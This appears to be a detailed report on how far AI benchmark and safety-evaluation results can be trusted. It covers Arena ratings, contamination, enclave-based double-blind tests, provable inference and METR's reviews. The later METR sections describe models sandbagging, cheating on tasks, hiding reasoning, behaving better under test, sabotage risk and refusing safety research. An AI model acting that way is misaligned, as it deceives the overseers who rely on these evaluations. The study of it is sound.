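Arena ranks models by visitors' votes rather than against an answer key. A visitor types in any request, gets replies from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena calls each contest a battle. Arena began in 2023 as an academic project, and by 2025 companies and journalists widely treated its ranking as a measure of which model was best.

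Counting wins would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and games. It gives each model a rating, R, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

On LMArena, two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote against the other, and a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance. A computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. The formula also gives odds for models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A has a 76% chance of beating C.

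The votes are a sample, so every rating contains some luck. Different visitors would have asked different questions and produced a slightly different rating. This luck is harmless if a developer has to publish whatever rating it gets, because the rating is as likely to be too low as too high.

### Llama 4 and the private variants

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the LMArena leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that users were puzzled because they didn't find it better than lower-ranked models. Meta had entered a version optimised for conversation, not the one it gave the public. In a statement reposted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection, added the public version to the ranking and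 announced new rules.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem was much wider. They analysed about 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and explained that the study grew out of their experience of submitting those models. They had an interest in the outcome, but also first-hand knowledge of how the system worked.

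"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified unreleased models by collecting thousands of head-to-head comparisons from LMArena between January and March 2025 and recording what the anonymous models replied about their own identity. It attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten to Google. A separate leaderboard for models that interpret images had another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43. Models can be wrong about who made them, so the exact count is uncertain. LMArena confirmed that it had helped Meta with testing before the release, as it had helped many others.

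Singh and colleagues did not see the private variants' scores, so they could not measure how much Meta had gained. Instead, they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models ranked between them. Then they submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. A company that can choose which score becomes public can climb several places without improving its model.

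The researchers also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from battles, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. Some companies' models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. The data can be useful for training. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related automated test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

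### The best of 27 equal models

The effect of choosing the best score can be worked out without knowing anything about Meta's variants. Imagine 27 variants that are exactly equally good. Each one's measured rating is its true rating plus some luck, and the luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the ratings scatter. For any single variant, the chance of scoring more than 2σ too high is only about 2.3%. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

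1 − 0.977^27 ≈ 0.47

or nearly half. On average, the highest of the 27 exceeds the true rating by

σ × ∫ z · 27 · φ(z) · Φ(z)^26 dz ≈ 2.0σ

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the share of the curve below z. A developer that publishes only the best score therefore gains about two standard deviations from luck alone.

The gain in points depends on the number of votes. The two identical copies of Cohere's model each had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, σ is about 11, and the best of 27 such variants would score about 21 points too high. More generally, σ is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, if a model wins about half its battles, its opponents' ratings are well established, and there are no ties. The table shows the expected inflation, in rating points, for equally good variants.

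| Votes per variant | σ | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Going from one variant to ten inflates the score much more than going from ten to 50, and extra votes reduce the inflation but never remove it.

Real variants differ in quality, so the winner's lead is only partly luck. Suppose the measurement error σ is 10 points and the variants' true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, and the best of 27 scores about 28 points above average. About half of that lead is luck, and the rest reflects a higher true rating. That second half is a legitimate gain if the developer releases the winning variant, though only in what Arena's voters like. If the developer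 releases a different version, as Meta did, users don't get that gain.

### LMArena's reply and its new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects several of the study's claims, above all its estimate of the inflation. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of private testing but described the result inconsistently. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants would differ. LMArena itself estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table above and much more plausible than 100 as an estimate of the effect of luck alone.

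LMArena's answer to the experiment with identical models is less convincing. It correctly pointed out that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. But the study argued that developers could exploit that noise by choosing among scores.

The organisers also denied any favouritism. They said their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in 2025, including those that interpret images. If so, the rules were the same for every provider, though Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs. But someone looking at a score can't tell from the policy whether it is the only one or the best of 27.

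One dispute, over open models' share of the battles, was mostly about definitions. LMArena put the share at 40.9% and said the study's figure of 8.8% left out models such as Meta's Llama. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, whose developers publish more than the finished model. The study counts open-weight models such as Llama separately, and the two groups together make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

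LMArena's objection to the training experiment was stronger. ArenaHard uses an AI model to judge answers to 500 fixed questions, so doubling a model's win rate there does not show that the model would gain as much with human voters.

LMArena's best defence was that the inflation fades after release as new visitors vote. New votes carry no selection bias because they weren't used to choose the model. If a model was picked after 2,000 votes and then collects 2,000 more, an average of all 4,000 contains about half the original inflation. Leaving out the old votes would remove it. LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

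Under its current policy, Arena (2026) labels any model that providers tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until it has "enough" new votes, but doesn't say how many that is. Other rules address what happened with Llama 4. If a model goes on the leaderboard shortly before its public release, the provider must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired, after Singh and colleagues reported that 205 had dropped out of use without notice, compared with 47 on the official list.

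Arena did not adopt the study's main recommendation to publish every score, including those of private variants. It still shares private scores only with the provider, which can withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Providers can still test several variants at once with no fixed limit, although Singh and colleagues had suggested a maximum of about three. But once Arena starts testing a public model, the provider can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. Readers can therefore put more trust in a rating based on many votes since release than in one announced on launch day.

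### Epoch's check of developers' own scores

Epoch AI tested whether the inflation suspected after FrontierMath and Llama 4 extends to other scores that developers publish. It ran GPQA Diamond, a public set of very hard science questions, on one model from each of eight developers and compared the results with the developers' reported scores.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference |
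|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Even Llama 4 Maverick, the model behind the Arena dispute, was within three points of its reported score. Mistral had not reported its own score, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

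The check could have missed small exaggerations. Epoch's own scores have standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so the check would flag only results overstated by about four to six points or more. Six of the eight reported scores are higher than Epoch's, by an average of 1.4 points. That could be chance, or developers may tend slightly to report their best run. The check would also miss a model that had seen the questions in training, because both scores would be too high and would still agree.

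GPQA's questions are also public, so any outsider with access to a model can repeat the test, and a developer that made up a score would risk exposure within days. OpenAI did not face that risk with its 25% on FrontierMath, nor did Meta with the scores of its private variants, because outsiders had no access to the systems that produced them.

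## Secret test questions: preventing contamination without losing scrutiny

Preventing contamination is the one common reason for withholding details that can make an evaluation better. Outsiders can repeat a test with public questions, such as GPQA Diamond, but models may have already been trained on them. Keeping the questions secret makes the score more trustworthy, but outsiders can't check whether the questions were any good.

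### How published questions reach a model

Developers train language models on text from much of the internet, so a benchmark posted online can accidentally end up in the training data. Filtering out the original file may not be enough, because people copy questions into other datasets and discuss the solutions on forums, often in different words. A developer can also deliberately tune a model on the test, or on practice questions that closely resemble it. A model that can search the web may find the answer during the test, even if the question appeared after its training ended.

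Questions can leak even if nobody publishes them. Evaluators usually test a private model through its API, the interface that customers' software uses to send it requests, so the developer's servers receive every question in readable form. Developers can promise not to keep records, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a developer that intends to honor this promise could accidentally let questions into later training.

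Evaluators can detect contamination by writing new questions that closely match an old public set and checking whether scores fall. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems modelled on the popular public benchmark GSM8K. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models of the time showed little sign of memorisation.

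Trask and colleagues cite two other studies. Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for leaked benchmark data in 31 models, and Trask's team reads the results as strong evidence of leakage in about half of them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the study's abstract mentions only "substantial instances". Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that contamination raises scores more for larger models and for models exposed to more of the test. The largest models, whose scores attract the most attention, may therefore gain the most from a leak.

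A public benchmark can also become less useful over time. In 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models fix real software bugs. OpenAI's audit found that some automatic checks rejected fixes that worked, and there were signs that models had seen the published solutions. Publishing the benchmark caused the apparent contamination, but it also gave outsiders a chance to notice the faulty checks.

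### What outsiders can no longer check

Wrong answers in the key are the most obvious danger of a secret test, as FrontierMath's errors showed. If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 90%, and readers who don't know about the errors will mistake the missing ten points for a weakness in the model. They also won't know to suspect a score well above 90%, even though a model is unlikely to give the same wrong answers as the key unless it has seen them.

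Scoring is harder to check when a question has no single right answer. In a safety test, a model might open with a warning and then give the dangerous instructions. One grader might fail that response and another might pass it, and a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell which rule the graders used.

Questions can also be accurate and fairly graded but cover the wrong things. For example, a hundred good questions in English reveal little about how a model behaves in Malay. When the questions are secret, the developer can't challenge an unfair one either, or see exactly which requests its model mishandled.

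### What evaluators can publish instead

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), lists several purposes for disclosure, including helping readers judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, letting other evaluators replicate the evaluation "or the methods it employs". Replicating the methods doesn't require the original questions, so an evaluator can serve most of these purposes while keeping the questions secret.

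| Published in place of the full test | What readers can learn | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Sample questions | What the questions look like and, if the choice was random, roughly how many are faulty | Whether a hand-picked sample resembles the rest |
| The procedure for writing and grading questions | Whether the plan suits the conclusion | Whether the writers and graders followed it |
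| The number of questions, with a margin of error | How far luck could have moved the score | Whether the questions are sound or relevant |
| Retired questions | Whether earlier scores rested on good questions | Whether the current questions are as good |
| The full test, after a delay | Everything that a public test would show | Anything about the questions before the release date |
| A cryptographic hash of the test | Whether the evaluator changed the test afterwards, once the questions come out | Whether the test was any good to begin with |

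MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, uses several of these for AILuminate, a test of whether models respond safely to hazardous prompts. It keeps most of the prompts hidden but provides a practice set. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the kinds of people who might write hazardous prompts, the categories of hazard, and the guidelines for deciding whether a response is "violating". A reader who thinks the guidelines are too lenient can object without seeing the hidden prompts. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve so it can replace the ones in use.

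Even a small sample can expose a bad test if the evaluator chooses it at random. Suppose that 42% of the questions are faulty, as in FrontierMath, and that experts can recognise a faulty question when they see one. The chance that ten random questions are all sound is

0.58^10 ≈ 0.004

or less than half a percent. Ten published questions would almost certainly have revealed the problem. They are much less useful for detecting a lower error rate. If 10% of the questions are faulty, ten random ones will all be sound about 35% of the time. An evaluator that picks its ten best questions proves only that it has ten good questions.

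The number of questions matters because every test is a sample of the questions that the evaluator could have asked. If a model gets 60% on 50 hidden questions, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.14

or about 14 points either way. On an unlimited supply of similar questions, the model might score anywhere from 46% to 74%. A rival with 70% on another 50 questions might be no better. With 500 questions the margin would shrink to about four points. The formula takes the questions as sound and independent of one another, so the true uncertainty may be larger. An evaluator can't blame contamination for leaving out the number of questions, since the number gives a developer nothing to train on.

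An evaluator can use a cryptographic hash to address a different suspicion, that it dropped or rewrote questions after seeing the results. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same string. The evaluator publishes the string before testing, then publishes the questions when it retires them years later. Anyone can then hash the questions and check whether the strings match.

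The method has two weak points. If the file holds something short, such as a single whole number, an outsider can hash every likely number until one matches, so the evaluator must add a long random string to the file before hashing it. An evaluator could also prepare five tests, publish five hashes, and later reveal only the test with the most convenient result. Readers should therefore count the published hashes as well as check that the revealed test matches one of them. *Hashmarks* uses cryptography for a related purpose, to let experts in a dangerous subject contribute to a test without exposing the correct answers.

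### Why both sides need privacy

These substitutes help the public, but they don't stop the questions from reaching the developer through its API. The developer also has secrets to protect, above all the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that an evaluation must protect both parties' privacy and that existing methods neglect the evaluator's.

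They define the problem with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E and R_M be the same things with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs information that the other wants to hide. For example, an evaluator may want to inspect the model's weights, while the developer wants to see the questions its model failed so that it can dispute or fix the failures. This information includes assurances, such as a guarantee that the evaluator tested the same version that customers use.

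Evaluators have reasons for privacy besides preventing contamination and leaks of hazardous material. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer who knows how an evaluator measures success can build a model to satisfy the measure, even without seeing the questions. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles because testing it through OpenAI's servers would have exposed the fully private set.

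The developer could instead give the evaluator the weights, so that the evaluator can run the model on its own machines. This works for open-weight models, but Trask and colleagues know of no case in which the developer of a leading private model gave an outside evaluator a readable copy of the weights to protect a benchmark.

### The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it for a general audience. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test of the same model with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. OpenMined,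 another non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the tests.

The tests ran in a secure enclave, isolated computing hardware that runs an agreed program on confidential inputs and releases only agreed outputs. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so the company that owns the computer can't read it. It also uses a secret key to sign a hash of the running software. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets someone check remotely what a machine is running before sending it anything.

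Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its prompts and its own code.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a rented machine. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed hash and compares it with the hash of the software it expects.
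4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to practise on.
5. Each uploads its confidential material and code to the enclave, with sensitive parts of the code blacked out if necessary.
6. Each reviews and approves what it can see of the other's code.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they agreed on beforehand.

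The developer's blacked-out code in step 5 might copy the prompts and send them out, and the evaluator would have approved it unknowingly. The designers therefore let hidden code use only operations from an approved list, which allows safe operations such as adding two tables of numbers but excludes opening a network connection. The evaluator can check that none of the operations could send the prompts out, without learning how Google arranged them, which is the valuable part.

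The pilot did not fully meet this design. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so the parties could not inspect or restrict all of its code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders could not rebuild the system and confirm that it matched the version in use.

An enclave protects its users only if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not conspire against them. This required more trust here because Google was both the cloud company and the company from which AVERI was hiding its prompts. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation.

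Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is a stronger claim than the technical report supports. The pilot gave good protection against the accident that Trask and colleagues worry about most, in which prompts end up in a log and later in training data. It gave weaker protection against deliberate cheating by Google, though Google would need a very strong motive to subvert its own cloud security for the prompts. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and it counts in their favour that they described these gaps.

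The pilot was still a large advance on the previous trial. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute tried the method in 2024 with only GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a public biology dataset. In the 2026 pilot, both sides put something valuable at risk, although Google did not use its most valuable model. MINT Research notes that Google had described Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 family, which had been on general sale for a year.

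Flash-Lite also ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, whereas the largest models need many chips. The team next aims to extend the encryption across multiple chips. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia's measurements of the chip. They found legal agreements and code review a bigger burden than this overhead.

### What the test found

The public learned that the method works but learned almost nothing about Gemini. AVERI took no payment for its test, and it alone decrypted and graded the responses. According to MINT Research, it then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a score. Trask and colleagues name the subjects of the prompts, which included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, but don't say how many prompts there were.

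Contamination can't explain these omissions, because neither an overall score nor a count would reveal a prompt. If the test was small, its wide margin of error might be a good reason to play down the score. But as in the earlier cases, the sponsor has seen results that the public hasn't. The enclave can enforce any agreement about who receives the results, including one to keep them private.

Even a published score would have been hard to compare with other models' AILuminate scores, because AVERI's staff judged the responses. MLCommons normally uses specially trained AI models for this, and they may judge borderline answers differently than people do.

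### FlashProve and the identity of the model

An enclave can show which program ran during a test, but customers use the model on other machines, where the developer may run something else. With both Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's o3, the version behind a famous score differed from the one released. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company selling access to a model could quietly replace it with a cheaper one, which would make benchmark results less reliable. Users might not notice, because they see only the replies, and a cheaper model's replies can look much the same.

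Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a research prototype for detecting such a switch. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works much like the hash of a secret test. With each reply, it then provides a mathematical proof that the committed weights produce that reply from the question asked. Anyone with the commitment, the question and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights. This kind of proof is called a zkSNARK. The "zk" stands for "zero knowledge", meaning that the proof reveals nothing about the secret beyond the truth of the claim.

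An evaluator would check the replies in its test against the commitment, and customers would later do the same with their own replies. If every proof passes, the evaluator and the customers used the same weights. Bucknall and colleagues had suggested a simpler form of this, giving each version of a model an arbitrary identification number. But that requires trusting the developer to report the number truthfully, whereas a false proof should fail the check.

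Anthropic tried FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main measurements:

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Prepare the commitment | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Produce proofs | About 110 tokens (units of text) per second on one H100 |
| Store the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
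| Check that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| Extra computing, compared with ordinary use | About 72 times per chip, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

At these rates, a test of 1,000 such requests would take about 2.6 hours to prove on one chip and nearly five hours to check, and the proofs would take up about 19 gigabytes. An evaluator could manage that. A company with millions of customers could hardly prove every reply, but it might prove a small random sample.

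The prototype can't yet handle most serious evaluations. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than a model produces in a long software task, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). It works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their network for each token. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to produce a proof might reveal information about the weights. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code match.

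A more basic limitation is that FlashProve proves replies from a simplified version of the model. This version uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks its next word in the same way, while commercial models use approximate decimal arithmetic and usually some randomness. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that an honest provider's normal replies may therefore differ from the ones it can prove.

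Song's alternative leaves the normal system alone and checks random samples of its calculations afterwards. If half of the calculations are false, one random check misses the fraud half the time, and the chance that 105 checks all miss it is 1/2^105, which is practically zero. The method is weaker against smaller-scale fraud. Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the words in every reply and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples, which takes more computation. Another recent system, *Sable* (2026), proves a model's calculations exactly, but the weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

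Enclaves can also do this. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a prototype that runs a benchmark inside an enclave and lets users verify that they are dealing with the model that passed. This avoids the enormous amount of computation FlashProve needs, but, as Song points out, users have to trust the chip manufacturer's keys and hardware.

### A perfect proof of a bad test

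Secure enclaves and FlashProve establish where an answer came from, but they don't check the question. Suppose an evaluator labels 100 easy sums "biological weapons test" and runs them in a flawless enclave. Neither party sees the other's secrets, the attestation shows that exactly the agreed software ran, and FlashProve confirms that the model on sale gave every answer. The result would still reveal nothing about biological weapons.

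Real tests fail in less obvious ways. A model could do well on AILuminate's hazardous prompts by refusing anything that sounds dangerous, including a nurse's question about overdoses. Or the prompts could be cruder than those of a patient attacker, who might split a harmful request into several innocent-looking ones. To find such faults, someone who knows the subject has to read the questions. Instead of publishing the test, an evaluator can show the questions to an independent specialist who promises to keep them confidential but remains free to publish an opinion of them.

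## METR's reviews for OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit evaluator, does much of its work through this kind of confidential reading. OpenAI and Anthropic let it test unreleased models and read internal documents, and METR then publishes its opinion. It studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of them.

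### METR's money and access

Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI. She told TIME, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. METR was part of the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, until December 2023.

METR is funded by donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds. It also gets money from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments, according to METR's *Updates*. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it bars donations from employees of the leading ones. But it does use the companies' models extensively for free, for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

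METR still depends on developers for early access to unreleased models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### The GPT-5 evaluation

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. A short time horizon suggests that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe on its own, if it performed as well as it could in the tests.

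METR had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning to check whether the model was underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that this was unlikely. The review also caught the model cheating on many tasks.

OpenAI had to approve the report before METR could publish it. The report included a "Note on independence" about this. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, gave more detail in a comment on LessWrong. He listed three kinds of material that METR had redacted:

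- details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had answered
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August

Sato repeated the note's assurance that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought OpenAI's review was reasonable for a document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

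Someone who had seen the full text said what was missing, which is more than most readers of a redacted report get. The most serious omission is probably the checklist wording. Without it, readers can't tell whether OpenAI gave an assurance like "We did not train the model to hide its reasoning" or a much weaker one like "we are not aware of having done so".

### What fails if an answer is false

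The assurance checklist is a set of statements that METR asks a developer to confirm or deny, with a brief explanation. The statements cover facts that METR needs for its argument but can't test from outside. Two months later, METR published a full checklist in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and described it as similar to the one for GPT-5. The table paraphrases six statements from the published checklist.

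| What the developer confirms | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|
| It did not train the model in a way that would quietly hide a dangerous ability | Low scores no longer show that the model lacks the ability |
| METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company | The measured time horizon is too short, by an unknown amount |
| The model has no surprising extra features, such as learning during use or notes shared between many copies | Tests of one copy understate what the model can do inside the company |
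| The model does not do unusually large amounts of computation between the visible pieces of its reasoning | The model could plan something without writing it down |
| The developer did not penalise the model for writing about deception or cheating | The model may have learned to leave such thoughts out of its reasoning |
| Monitoring during training that should have caught deliberate underperformance found none | METR loses one of its reasons to believe that the model was trying |

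A false answer from the developer would mainly undermine METR's findings about what a model can't do. If, without cheating, a model completes a task that takes a person two hours, it can do two-hour tasks, whatever its developer wrote on a form. But a capable model that had learned to hide its intentions could fail hard tasks on purpose and leave innocent-looking reasoning behind. METR would see the same transcripts as it would from a weak model, so it has to rely on the developer's answers when it concludes that a model is safe because it is weak.

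Anthropic later told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4, the model under review. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its own report. METR could not have found this mistake by testing the model. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead METR, but even a cooperative developer may not know exactly what its training did.

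METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers against what employees believed by asking to interview staff who had not seen them. Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers and let METR approach other employees in private. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's, so the interviews provided very little verification of the company's many answers.

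### Reviewing the developer's own argument

Unlike the GPT-5 evaluation, METR's work for Anthropic was a review of the company's own argument. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison the training data of its successors. METR read the argument, including the parts hidden from the public, and published its criticisms, but did not build a separate case.

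Readers of such a review can see the argument and the objections to it, and can judge whether the objections are serious. However, the developer chooses the argument and most of the evidence.

Anthropic based its argument on three claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at long and complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed with the claim about long tasks and mostly agreed with the other two. METR mainly objected that a model might act on bad intentions by something like instinct, without writing them down. The discovery about training pressure made this more plausible. METR still agreed that the overall risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

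METR also assessed Anthropic's redactions. It considered how extensive they were, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the hidden text mattered to any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and justified, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers know that no other text was removed.

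One hidden passage did matter to Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. The argument relied partly on an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) had gone into Opus 4. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep the figure secret but recommended telling readers that it existed, and Anthropic did so. METR could not directly verify the estimate, so its approval of the redaction did not confirm that the figure was accurate.

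In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. That report had five redactions, four of them labelled "intellectual property protection". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published some information from one redacted passage with little downside. METR could make these small complaints only because it had read the redacted text.

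### Why METR published two versions

A developer that sees a draft review can fix its report before the review comes out. The review then either criticises problems that have been fixed or omits criticisms that were correct when made. In 2025 METR published only the final version of its review of Anthropic's report. An earlier draft listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones. Anthropic had addressed many of METR's objections, but readers could not see which ones.

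In 2026 METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report. It received the report on 11 February and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then wrote a second review, which dropped two significant issues and six minor ones and listed everything it had removed. METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the original report.

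This seems like the right choice because the revised report benefited from weeks of free criticism, and a reader who saw only that version would overestimate how well Anthropic could assess its own model without help. The revised review is also useful because it credits the company for its corrections.

METR also marked objections that it had withdrawn after private correspondence, and sometimes it could tell readers why. For example, Anthropic's report gave no score for a test of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it, and METR dropped its complaint after learning that the score was low. METR had also questioned why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. It withdrew that objection after Anthropic explained the cause, but it did not publish the explanation.

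METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it was uncertain about one of the main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Models can sometimes recognise an artificial test and may behave better because of it. METR admitted that it was more confident in the overall conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

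### The survey of 16 employees

METR's harshest review, published on 8 May 2026, covered the section of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research, the danger that AI could take over scientific work and speed up progress too much. Opus 4.6 had become too good for most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

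Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could, although three had initially answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company had counted that missing answer as a "no".

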